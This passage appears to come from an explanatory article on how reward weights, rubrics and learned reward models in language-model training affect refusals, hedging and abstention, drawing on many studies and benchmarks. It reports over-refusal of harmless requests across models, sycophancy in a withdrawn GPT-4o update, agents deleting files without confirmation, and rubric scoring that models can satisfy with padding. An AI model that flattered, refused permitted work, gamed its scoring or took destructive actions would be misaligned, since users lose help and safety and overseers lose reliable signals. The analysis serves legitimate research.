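If a group of four criteria has 40% of the weight and the model has a 90% chance of meeting each of the first three, raising its chance of meeting the fourth adds 0.29 to the expected reward per unit of probability. If those three chances are only 30%, it adds 0.01. In a plain sum with equal weights, it would always add 0.1. Grouping therefore encourages the model to finish a nearly completed group instead of collecting easy points elsewhere.

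The researchers also scored their edited answers under this remedy, including its failure conditions. Adding a needless high-risk test now lowered the score by 5.8 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 2.2, more than under the plain sum, but naming a medical item without analysing it still added 2.2, so a model could still make up for the missing advice.

Compensation persists because the reward adds up the groups' scores. Putting every criterion in one group would prevent it, but then a single failure would reduce the whole score to zero. When the researchers tried this, all the responses within a set received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets sampled during training, so those sets provided no training signal. The resulting model scored the same on the physicians' criteria as the model trained with several groups, but it met fewer of the ordinary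 criteria.

### Points for handling uncertainty

A rubric can directly reward caution that a rater comparing two answers might overlook. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), the source of the physicians' criteria, covers 5,000 health conversations. One of its seven themes is responding under uncertainty, and a response can earn points for recognising what isn't known and adjusting its advice accordingly. OpenAI developed the benchmark with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025).

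If a warranted hedge is worth 5 of the 50 points available for a conversation, a response that omits it can still score 90%. The survey reports that the best models' average scores had doubled within a year, but the models were still unreliable at asking for missing information, and their worst-case performance was a third lower. Because an overall score can improve substantially while an important safe behaviour remains weak, developers need to examine the scores for such behaviours separately.

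### A larger weight can produce a worse result

A score's influence on training depends on its weight and on how much the score varies between responses. If a policy's responses to a prompt differ by 0.4 in helpfulness and 0.05 in safety, equal weights give helpfulness eight times as much influence.

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well reward weights control what a model learns. They trained models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams, and software scored each diagram for correct syntax, readability and fidelity to the description. The reward was a weighted sum of the three scores, with a penalty of 1 for an invalid diagram. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on example diagrams, with scores averaged over valid diagrams.

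| Weights in the reward | Syntax | Readability | Fidelity | Valid diagrams out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| 60% on syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| 60% on readability | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| 60% on fidelity | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |

In each case, the quality with 60% of the weight was worse than with equal weights. Under the syntax-weighted reward, valid diagrams from the equally weighted model would average 0.86, while those from the model trained on that reward average only 0.68. The reward therefore didn't favour poor syntax, and training must have failed to find the better policy.

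Rombach and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model's diagrams differed little in syntax. Their algorithm, like GRPO, learns from differences within a small group of responses, so when one quality dominates the reward but hardly varies, the signal may be mostly noise. They also think that focusing on one of the three qualities can disrupt a structure they all depend on.

Chance may also explain much of the result. Rombach and colleagues programmed the equal-weight reward in two ways that should give identical scores. After fine-tuning, one version produced a syntax score of 0.926 and the other 0.869. Without fine-tuning, the scores were 0.664 and 0.839, although the second version produced only 39 valid diagrams. Two runs with the same reward can thus differ by 0.17, which is not far below the 0.26 difference between the syntax-weighted and equal-weight models.

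The larger Qwen2.5-14B didn't show the same collapse. Its syntax score was 0.881 with the extra weight and 0.888 without it, and putting 60% of the weight on readability raised its readability score from 0.923 to 0.946. The study gives developers a reason to check what a safety weight achieves before they rely on it, though it doesn't establish that emphasising a quality generally makes it worse.

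### Adding a reward for what users like

Adding a reward can weaken the existing ones even if their weights stay the same. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether users of its chatbot would mark a response with a heart. Users do this for about 0.1% of messages, often when a conversation ends warmly. The researchers kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and gave the new reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. When the new reward's weight is 0.3, safety's share of the total weight falls from 30% to 23%.

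They then compared the three chatbots with real users, at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The safety score also fell, by a similar amount for both new weights. Both chatbots trained for hearts ended their responses with follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?", about half as often as before. This shows that a reward can discourage a behaviour nobody meant to target, although these questions differ from the ones a careful assistant asks before acting.

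The new reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals, since users rarely give hearts to a response that turns them down. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of its training data with a safety classifier, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias. That protection may be incomplete, because they paired each reward model with its own prompts and used adversarial ones for the safety reward. If a request that warrants a refusal appeared among the ordinary prompts used for the heart reward, the safety reward wouldn't apply to it directly.

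Han and colleagues suggest that future training should optimise for hearts only when the helpfulness score is high enough, rather than add the rewards together. This would stop a cheerful goodbye from making up for an unhelpful response. A similar condition on safety could protect valid refusals.

OpenAI had a related problem with its April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, which it withdrew because the new version was too sycophantic (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). OpenAI's longer account, *expanding on sycophancy*, explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

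For example, suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer one point higher than a flattering one, while the new reward scores the flattering answer three points higher. If the developer adds the new reward with a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher overall, even though the primary reward hasn't changed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. It's therefore uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from the new reward.

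## Where does a learned reward model differ from a fixed weighting scheme?

Unlike a fixed weighting scheme, a learned reward model can score a refusal high on one prompt and low on another without anyone labelling the prompts. Whether it does so depends on the comparisons it learned from and on which prompts it can tell apart.

### When a reward model confuses two kinds of prompt

Suppose that every pair in a preference dataset sets a refusal against an answer, and that 10% of the prompts are harmful. Raters prefer the refusal in 90% of the pairs on harmful prompts and 20% of the pairs on harmless ones. Over the whole dataset, they prefer the refusal in

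0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27

of the pairs. A reward model that can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt has to use the same score gap, Δ, for both. Fitting it means choosing Δ to minimise

−0.27 × log σ(Δ) − 0.73 × log(1 − σ(Δ))

where σ is the logistic function. The minimum lies where σ(Δ) = 0.27, so Δ is log(0.27/0.73), or −0.99. The reward model therefore scores refusals about a point below answers everywhere, including on the prompts where nine raters in ten chose the refusal.

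A reward model that can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones fits each kind separately. Its gap is log(0.9/0.1), or +2.20, on harmful prompts and log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, on harmless ones. The table applies the exponential formula to a policy that refused half the prompts of each kind before training.

| Reward model | Harmful prompts refused, β = 1 | Harmless prompts refused, β = 1 | Harmful, β = 0.25 | Harmless, β = 0.25 |
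|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't distinguish them | 27% | 27% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Distinguishes them | 90% | 20% | 99.98% | 0.4% |

The same raters and the same comparisons can thus make refusals of harmful prompts either rare or nearly universal.

Most reward models probably fall in between. Suppose one detects something suspicious in 60% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. Raters preferred the refusal 60% of the time on the suspicious prompts and 23% of the time on the rest. At β = 1, the policy refuses 45% of all harmful prompts, but only 23% of the harmful prompts in which the reward model detects nothing suspicious.

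Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this problem. The reward model that confuses the prompts always predicts that raters will prefer the answer, and it is right in 73% of pairs. The one that distinguishes them is right in 81%. That eight-point gain in accuracy corresponds to an increase in refusals of harmful prompts from 27% to 90%.

The mix of prompts in the dataset also acts as a weight that nobody chose. If more than 43% of the prompts were harmful, the confused reward model would score refusals above answers on every prompt, and the policy would refuse harmless requests more often.

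A designer could avoid the pooling by setting separate scores for harmful and harmless prompts, but each prompt then needs a label. If the labels come from a classifier that misses 40% of harmful prompts, training will treat those prompts as harmless.

The policy must also be able to tell which prompts are harmful. With the accurate reward model, refusing earns an average of −1.03 points across all prompts. If the policy can't tell the prompts apart, the best single refusal rate it can use for all of them at β = 1 is 26%, almost the same as with the confused reward model.

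### Learned and fixed rewards for "I don't know"

When a model can abstain, a fixed scheme can also respond to context without such labels, because the average score for answering depends on how often the model is right. The scheme needs an answer key during training, whereas a reward model has to judge from the text whether an answer is likely to be correct.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a binary and a ternary reward on factual questions. The binary reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Abstaining therefore scores the same as an error, and answering has the higher expected reward whenever the model has any chance of being right. The ternary reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering is better only when that chance is above one half. The baselines include RLHF and RLKF (reinforcement learning from knowledge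 feedback), which both use learned reward models.

The table gives averages over four question sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of questions on which the model abstained, calculated by subtracting the percentages of right and wrong answers from 100. The second is the percentage of attempted answers that were right. "With documents" means the model also received retrieved web pages or encyclopaedia passages.

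| Training | Llama | Llama with documents | Qwen | Qwen with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 14.8 / 38 | 8.2 / 41 | 15.9 / 27 | 14.9 / 45 |
| RLHF | 21.5 / 26 | 7.5 / 46 | 15.7 / 26 | 12.6 / 48 |
| RLKF | 40.4 / 42 | 27.6 / 51 | 44.4 / 30 | 50.0 / 63 |
| Binary reward | 0 / 37 | 0.1 / 52 | 0.8 / 29 | 2.0 / 49 |
| Ternary reward | 48.5 / 60 | 36.8 / 70 | 68.5 / 59 | 47.8 / 72 |

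Abstention rates depended more on what the reward credited than on whether it was learned. For Llama without documents, the rates differed by 48.5 points between the two fixed rewards and by 18.9 points between the two learned ones. The binary reward produced the lowest rates, even though it didn't reflect any rater's dislike of "I don't know".

RLHF hardly changed the abstention rate in three of the four settings. In the fourth, Llama without documents, abstentions rose by almost seven points, but the model also gave a third fewer correct answers and made more errors. These results give little support to the idea that RLHF always suppresses abstention, but they don't refute it, because the effect of a learned reward depends on the preference data. Wei and colleagues give implementation details for GRPO, DPO and supervised fine-tuning, but not for the reward models behind the RLHF and RLKF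 baselines.

### How RLKF teaches a reward model to value abstention

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced RLKF in *Rejection Improves Reliability* and compared it with their own RLHF baseline. They trained the RLHF reward model only on public preference data about helpfulness. For RLKF, they trained that model further on pairs designed to show what the policy knows.

The preference pairs for arithmetic questions were made by sampling several answers to each question and checking them with a calculator. If every answer was right, the pair ranked a correct answer above a refusal. If every answer was wrong, it ranked a refusal above a wrong answer. If the results were mixed, it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one and included no refusal. The pairs for GSM8K word problems were made without an answer key. They ranked an answer above a refusal when more than half of the samples agreed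 with one another, and a refusal above an answer when fewer than half did.

The RLHF baseline therefore learned from ordinary judgements of helpfulness, and RLKF from comparisons built to reward warranted abstentions. If Wei and colleagues followed the same recipes, their results show how much the data can matter. For Llama without documents, for example, abstentions rose from 21.5% with RLHF to 40.4% with RLKF. These results don't show what a reward model would learn from typical human raters, who usually can't tell which questions the policy would get right.

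RLKF ranks right answers above refusals and refusals above wrong answers, the same order as fixed scores of +1, 0 and −1. The order alone doesn't determine how confident a model must be for answering to score better than refusing, because that depends on where the refusal's score lies between the other two. For arithmetic, RLKF's preference pairs compare refusals with answers only when the samples are all right or all wrong, so the reward model has to extrapolate to questions with a mix of right and wrong samples. For word problems, the pairs do set a cut-off, at half of the samples agreeing, but the samples can also agree on a wrong answer.

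The size of the gap is also rather arbitrary. In the earlier example, disagreement among raters fixed it at 2.20 points, because a wider gap would have fitted the dissenting 10% worse. Xu and colleagues' rule for arithmetic produces no such disagreement, so a reward model that learned it perfectly could keep reducing its loss by widening the gap, and the gap's final size would depend on how long training lasted.

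Xu and colleagues also trained a policy with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1. They used LLaMA 2-Chat 7B throughout. The last column below gives each model's arithmetic score under the same fixed rewards.

| Training | Refused | Right when it answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no system prompt | 4.5% | 37.8% | −0.23 |
| None, cautious system prompt | 44.9% | 43.7% | −0.07 |
| Fixed reward | 40.0% | 46.0% | −0.05 |
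| RLHF | 31.7% | 40.1% | −0.14 |
| RLKF | 56.2% | 72.8% | +0.20 |

The model trained with RLKF scored much higher on the fixed reward than the model trained on that reward. A model that refused every question would have scored zero, which is also higher than what the model trained on the fixed reward scored. The fixed scheme's poor result must therefore reflect a failure of training, and it is little evidence about the scores the scheme assigns.

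Wei and colleagues found the opposite order in their experiments, where the ternary reward beat RLKF by 10 to 28 points per 100 questions under the same scoring. In each paper, the researchers' own method beat the rival they ran as a baseline. Differences in algorithms, tuning and models could explain part of each result, so neither shows that one kind of reward is generally better.

It is also hard to say whether RLHF raised or lowered refusals in Xu and colleagues' experiment. The trained model refused seven times as often as the original model did without a system prompt, but less often than the original did with the cautious system prompt.

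RLKF and ternary training differed in how well they taught models when to abstain, and this difference may last. With documents, Qwen abstained about equally often after either method, but 63% of its answers were right after RLKF and 72% after ternary training. Without documents, RLKF raised Qwen's abstentions from 16% to 44%, but the share of right answers among its attempts rose only from 27% to 30%. Abstaining at random would have left that share at 27%. The ternary reward had an advantage because it compared every training answer with a reference answer.

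### When the answer check fails

That advantage disappears if the check is unreliable. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to decide whether an answer matched the reference. When they replaced it with a program that accepted only exact matches, Llama abstained on about 96% of questions from the CRAG set and got essentially none right. The program had marked many correct answers as wrong because they were worded differently from the reference.

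If the check recognises only 40% of correct answers, even a model that is always right will be marked right only 40% of the time. That is below the answering threshold of one half, so abstaining earns more than answering on every question. This differs from the collapse into abstention that Che and colleagues studied, because here abstaining is the best response to the recorded rewards.

Wei and colleagues also tried making the hand-set scores depend on the question. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and treated the question as beyond the model's knowledge if all were wrong. On those questions, they raised the reward for abstaining to +1. This raised Llama's abstentions with documents from almost none to 12% under the binary reward, but only from 37% to 39% under the ternary reward, where it also reduced correct answers by about two per 100 questions. The ternary reward already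 favours abstaining on questions that the model usually gets wrong, so marking some questions as beyond its knowledge added little.

The same knowledge was less useful as preference pairs. For questions beyond Llama's knowledge, Wei and colleagues paired "I don't know" with a wrong answer, and for the rest they paired a right answer with a wrong one. After DPO on these pairs, Llama with documents abstained on 8% of questions, the same as before training. Repeating the process with new pairs raised this to 24% after the third round, but it fell to 16% after the fourth. This shows that well-labelled comparisons don't guarantee a lasting change in behaviour, though it doesn't directly test a learned reward model, because DPO doesn't use a separate one.

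### Choosing a reward for each kind of prompt

Developers can combine the two approaches by using learned scores and deciding by hand where each applies. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) does this with a recipe called TARS, used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason before it responds to prompts that might be harmful. On harmful prompts, a moderation classifier scores the final answer for several kinds of harm. The reward is 1 if every score is below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus the highest score. On harmless prompts, the reward comes from GRM, a public reward model trained on general preferences.

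Kim and colleagues compared this split with using GRM on harmful prompts as well. They measured how often each model resisted attacks designed to elicit harmful answers, and how often it complied with harmless requests that look dangerous. The two designs achieved nearly the same trade-offs, but the split covered a wider range, so a developer could use it to get a safer model that refuses more often. The comparison supports only the wider range, although they write elsewhere in the paper that splitting the rewards gives a better trade-off.

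Their result suggests that GRM distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, at least on these datasets. If it had scored refusals low on both, the policy trained on it should have become much less safe. Another general reward model might not have done as well, since the five that Zheng and colleagues tested ranked refusals quite differently from one another.

Kim and colleagues also varied the share of harmful prompts in policy training from 10% to 90%. A larger share made the model safer but also increased its refusals of harmless requests. The exponential formula alone wouldn't predict this, because it treats each prompt separately. A policy that only partly distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts has to compromise between them, and a larger share of harmful prompts shifts that compromise towards refusing. With the gaps from the earlier example, a policy that couldn't distinguish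 them at all would refuse more than half the time once harmful prompts exceeded 39% of its training mix.

When trained only on harmful prompts, the model learned to refuse by default and its reasoning nearly disappeared. The safety reward gives a full score to a thoughtful refusal, a blank response or an irrelevant remark. Nothing in this reward favours helping with harmless requests, so the model helped with them less.

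Adding harmless prompts that look dangerous reduced needless refusals without reducing safety. The confused reward model in the derivation lacked such examples, in which a request's apparent danger differs from its actual danger. The trained policy's internal activations also separated these prompts from attacks more widely than the activations of models trained in other ways. Kim and colleagues measured this separation on a two-dimensional projection, so the result is only suggestive.

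### Weights set by a designer or by a judge

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) tested fixed and generated weights more directly, in training AI agents that use tools. Their reward has four dimensions: which tools the agent uses, what inputs it gives them, whether its final response is safe and whether it is helpful. For each training task, GPT-5.1 writes yes-or-no criteria, and programs check nearly all of them. Each dimension gets a score between −1 and 1, and the reward is a weighted average of the four.

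Loye and colleagues compared dimension weights fixed in advance with weights that a judge model chose for each task. Across three models, the fixed weights scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety, while the differences in tool-use ability ranged from −1.0 to +0.8. They therefore chose the fixed weights, which are simpler and easier to reproduce. Differences this small could easily come from chance.

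Both versions used criteria written for each task, so both rewards already depended heavily on context. The result indicates that a judge adds little by adjusting four broad weights once the criteria fit the task. It doesn't show that one fixed list of criteria would serve every task.

Two cruder rewards provide another comparison of hand-written and learned scoring. The first is a rule that gives 1 on harmful prompts for refusing without using a tool. On other prompts, it gives 1 for using tools, but if the prompt is sensitive, the tools must be safe. The second is a guard model, a network trained to detect unsafe behaviour, which returns +1 or −1. Each cell below gives average risk on four safety tests (lower is better), followed by tool-calling accuracy.

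| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.7 / 83.7 | 54.8 / 85.3 | 37.1 / 68.4 |
| Hand-written rule | 24.2 / 80.8 | 26.4 / 81.2 | Training failed |
| Guard model | 26.0 / 79.2 | 27.7 / 82.3 | Training failed |
| Rubric with fixed weights | 15.9 / 79.5 | 24.8 / 82.5 | 28.2 / 71.0 |

The hand-written rule and the learned guard model produced similar results, and both failed on the same model. More detailed scoring helped in every case, though only slightly on Qwen3-14B.

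The rule also gives 0 to an agent that responds to a harmless or sensitive request with a question and calls no tool. In one of Loye and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to clear unnecessary files. Most of the models trained with other methods deleted files, while the one trained with the rubric asked for confirmation. A single example doesn't show how often this happens, but the deletions are unsurprising given the rule's formula.

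Removing dimensions from the rubric gave mixed evidence about what happens to qualities that a reward leaves out. On Qwen3-8B, removing response safety cut the overall safety score from 84.1 to 72.1, and removing tool safety cut it to 78.4. Wang and Huang's theory of neglected dimensions predicts changes in this direction. But removing the dimension for safe tool inputs raised the safety score to 90.3 and lowered tool-calling accuracy by 3.8 points. The agents may have chosen worse inputs in ways that the safety tests didn't measure, or the criterion may have encouraged them to act when declining was safer.

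Generated criteria can contain errors. Loye and colleagues had people revise the rubrics for 200 tasks, and the revised versions were generally stricter. Scores from GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from scores from the revised rubrics by 0.115 on average, about as much as scores varied when GPT-5.1 wrote rubrics for the same tasks five times (0.120).

### Weights that respond to the policy's errors

A reward can also start with weights chosen by a designer and adjust them during training. In October 2026, Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, proposed such a method and tested it on medical questions. Each criterion belongs to one of four classes of importance: nice to have, should have, must have and contraindication (something the response must avoid). Each class has a fixed base weight, ω. The method sorts criteria into groups and gives each group an adjustment τ, so that a criterion's weight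 is

ω × exp(τ)

After each stage of training, a judge checks how often the policy failed the criteria in each group. The adjustment then changes by

η × (the group's failure rate − the average failure rate)

where η is a step size. Suppose that the base weights are 1, 2, 4 and 8, that η is 1, and that the policy fails one group of should-have criteria 60% of the time against an average of 40%. The group's τ rises by 0.2, which raises the weight of its criteria from 2 to 2.44.

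Fan and Yoon limit these changes to preserve the designer's priorities. No τ can exceed the smallest logarithmic gap between neighbouring classes, here log 2, so a weight can at most double or halve. They also keep the four classes in order within each category of criteria that respond in the same way when a fact in the prompt changes, but the order can reverse between categories. A should-have criterion in one category could reach a weight close to 4 while a must-have criterion in another fell towards 2.

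Raising the weight of criteria that the policy often fails could correct an underweighted safe behaviour. If a rubric rewards warranted hedges and the policy usually omits them, their weight rises even if nobody notices the problem. The adjustment can't help a behaviour that no criterion covers, because the judge records no failures for it. If a criterion wrongly penalised warranted hedges, each one would count as a failure and the penalty would grow.

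Larger weights also don't help if the judge gives credit for something the response doesn't contain. In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to attend checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met, so the reward doesn't train the policy to ask.

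To measure how often judges give credit for missing content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit in training and removed the content that a criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. When only generic statements were removed, the judges gave credit in 93% and 95% of cases. Fan and Yoon also found that the judges sometimes rewarded vague safety advice and defensive qualifications in place of what the rubric required. This error can make empty caution more common and useful caution rarer.

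The proposed remedy scores each criterion on three things and keeps only the lowest score: whether the response meets the requirement, whether it contains the relevant content, and whether evidence supports it. The remedy also pairs each training prompt with a version in which one important fact differs, such as the patient's age. A response that ignores this fact can't fully satisfy the rubrics for both versions. A separate step rewrites ambiguous criteria, and keeps a new wording only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a panel of reference judges without changing the requirement.

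On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, the full method was 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than GRPO with an unchanging judge, but only 0.2 to 1.8 points more accurate than the best of three newer training algorithms. For Qwen3-4B, freezing both the weights and the wording lowered the score on the hard part of HealthBench by 3.2 points. Each result comes from a single training run, and none of the tests measured refusals, so it isn't known whether the method would restore a neglected safe behaviour.

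The final rubric didn't work well as a fixed scheme. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-4B again, using that rubric from the start, the model scored 9.0 on the hard HealthBench questions. It had scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 with ordinary GRPO and 13.0 with the full method. Weights that suit a policy's late mistakes may be wrong for its early ones, so a developer who copied the final weights into a new project could lose most of the benefit.

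### Finding and repairing errors

An error in a fixed scheme, such as the agent rule's failure to reward questions, is often visible before training starts. Errors in the labels or the answer check are harder to notice, but a developer can find them by reviewing a sample of scored responses.

A learned reward model has to be tested prompt by prompt. In the opening example, a gap of −0.99 would be correct if raters preferred refusals 27% of the time on every prompt, and badly wrong if they preferred them 90% of the time on harmful ones. To check, a developer has to compare the scores of refusals and answers separately on known harmful and known harmless prompts. Collecting more comparisons from the same mix won't help if the reward model can't distinguish the prompts. Pairs of similar-looking prompts that call for opposite responses are more likely to help.

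| | Fixed weighting scheme | Learned reward model | Weights adjusted during training, as in MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the weights | The designer | Raters' choices and the mix of prompts in the dataset | The designer's classes of importance, adjusted for the policy's failures |
| Dependence on the prompt | Only through labels, an answer key or criteria written for the prompt | Possible, if the data and the model's features separate the contexts | Through criteria written for each prompt, though groups of criteria share adjustments |
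| Score for an unlisted behaviour | Whatever its category earns: "I think" changes nothing under +1/0/−1, and a question earns 0 under the agent rule | A score extrapolated from other comparisons, which can be a penalty | No credit, and no recorded failures that could raise its weight |
| How an error shows | In the written scores, or as very high or low abstention when the answer check fails | In score comparisons made separately for each context; overall accuracy can hide it | In credit that survives after someone deletes the required content |
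| How to repair it | Change the score, label or answer check, then retrain | Add comparisons that separate the contexts, or remove an unwanted direction from the activations, as Fein and colleagues did for hedges | Reword the criterion and check for evidence; a missing criterion still has to be added by hand |

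## Do finished models decline and hedge too rarely?

If low scores in training suppress cautious behaviour, released models should show too little of it. They often answer when they should abstain, but refusal rates vary much more between models. Given the same requests, some models refuse almost none and others almost all.

### Refusals across 19 models

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 protein-design requests to 19 models in May 2026. The requests came in sets of three that described the same task but each used a different protein. One set asks for a molecule that binds tightly to a target. In the benign version the target is a human protein, in the borderline version it comes from the tuberculosis bacterium, and in the dual-use version it is a bacterial toxin that US regulations restrict. Each model answered every request five times, and three judge models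 classified the responses.

Weidener and colleagues found refusal rates from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, included as a non-frontier comparison, to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. They subtracted each model's refusal rate on benign requests from its rate on dual-use ones to check whether it refused the right requests. This difference, Youden's J, is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use request and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both at the same rate.

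The last column below comes from a separate set of 15 explicit requests to make something more harmful, none of which stated a defensive or medical purpose.

| Model | All refusals | Benign | Dual-use | J | Clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 95% | 92% | 95% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 77% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% | 33% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
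| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 58% | 88% | 0.30 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46% | 3% | 82% | 0.79 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 21% | 4% | 42% | 0.38 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 4% | 17% | 0.13 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.6% | 0% | 1% | 0.01 | 1% |

Kimi refused most often but hardly distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones. Grok refused half as often and had the highest J of the 19 models.

J counts every answer to a dual-use request as a failure, although Weidener and colleagues worded those requests as legitimate research. If models are expected to refuse only the clearly harmful requests, Gemini's J rises from 0.13 to 0.92, well above Claude Opus 4.6's 0.67. So whether Gemini refuses too rarely depends on whether a model should help with research on dangerous pathogens.

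The clearly harmful requests leave less room for disagreement, and eight of the 19 models refused fewer than half of them. Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 attempts. The program that counted refusals searched for set phrases and may have missed some softly worded ones, but it agreed with the judges on 97% of a sample of other responses. The counts also don't show whether the answers would have helped anyone do harm.

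Models can also refuse less often in one language than in another. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four open-weight models from earlier generations on 100 prompts each in English and Somali. The models refused 83% to 100% of the prompts in English but only 5% to 60% in Somali. Llama-3.1-8B refused 100% in English and 7% in Somali. A model that understands little Somali may fail to recognise a dangerous request, so the gap needn't mean that its training discouraged refusals.

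### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal has a long history in chat models, as Lambert's example of the Linux process shows. Weidener and colleagues describe two benchmarks that measure it. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and OR-Bench expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts. OR-Bench's developers tested 32 models and reported that the more safety-aligned ones tended to refuse more harmless requests.

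The trade-off persists in recent models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports baseline refusal rates for six models on OR-Bench's hardest prompts, which are harmless, and on HarmBench's harmful requests. The models declined 7% to 33% of the harmless prompts and 71% to 98% of the harmful ones, counting requests to Claude Opus 5 that a provider's filter blocked as refusals. The model with the highest refusal rate on harmful requests also had the highest rate on harmless ones. Each model's two rates were 61 to 75 percentage points apart, so the six differed more in how readily they refused than in how well they told the prompts apart.

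Newer versions aren't necessarily better. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals of the benign protein-design requests rose from 33% to 77%, while refusals of the dual-use ones were already at 100%, so the extra refusals made J worse.

In medicine, by contrast, outright refusals have almost disappeared. *HealMed* (2026) counted responses that declined an open-ended medical question and gave no useful information. Across nine languages, GPT-4o did this 0.44% of the time, GPT-5.4 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash never. GPT-4o's rate was higher in Zulu, at 2%.

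These results suggest that training can raise or lower the refusal rate, depending on which kinds of request the developer's data and rewards mark as dangerous. They are hard to explain if training always makes refusals rarer.

### Abstaining on questions

Released models seem to err more consistently when they don't know an answer. When AA-Omniscience, the factual benchmark that Che and colleagues cited, launched in 2025, nearly all the leading models scored zero or below. A model with a negative score gave more wrong answers than right ones and would have scored zero by abstaining every time, so by the benchmark's standard it abstained too rarely. A user who minded errors less could reasonably prefer its answers.

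Questions that have no answer are a stricter test, because abstaining is right whatever the model knows. AbstentionBench has about 35,000 of these questions, covering six kinds of situation. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that results on AbstentionBench show neither larger models nor written reasoning solves the problem of failing to abstain. Its own benchmark extends the test to agents, which use tools to carry out tasks.

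### Holding back during a task

AgentAbstain contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in a single detail. In one, the agent should do as the user asks. In the other, that detail gives it a reason to refuse or ask a question. The instruction might not say which order to cancel, or it might contain contradictory requests. Sometimes the problem appears only during the work, such as when a necessary tool keeps failing or a file turns out to be under a legal hold.

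An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the first task and abstains on the second. One that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random scores at most 25% on average. About half the pairs are operational, meaning the agent is supposed to change something, such as a booking. For these, a program checks whether the agent took the critical action, and GPT-5.4 judges whether its final message declined or asked for clarification. The other pairs involve only requests for information, so GPT-5.4 alone judges them.

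Liu and colleagues ran 17 models on every pair. The first three columns below give the main results, and the fourth shows how the paired score changes if an agent earns full credit for silently doing nothing when it should abstain.

| Model | Acted correctly | Abstained correctly | Both | Both, with silence credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 65% | 59.5% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 79% | 59.4% | 64.1% |
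| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 61% | 52.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 44% | 39.7% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87% | 43% | 36.9% | 54.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 52% | 33.4% | 57.6% |
| Average of all 17 | 81% | 59% | 45.7% | 61.3% |

No model reached 60% on the main measure, and only Claude Opus 4.7 abstained correctly more often than it acted correctly. Doing well on the first task of a pair didn't predict abstaining on the second. If anything, the two were slightly negatively related.

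Silent inaction accounts for 17.8% of the runs in which an agent should have abstained. Liu and colleagues count it as a failure because it leaves the user with nothing to act on. Giving it half credit hardly changes the model ranking (the correlation with the original is 0.96), but giving it full credit lowers the correlation to 0.81. With full credit, Gemini 3.1 Pro stays first, Claude Opus 4.7 falls from a near tie for first to fifth, and Kimi rises from sixteenth to thirteenth.

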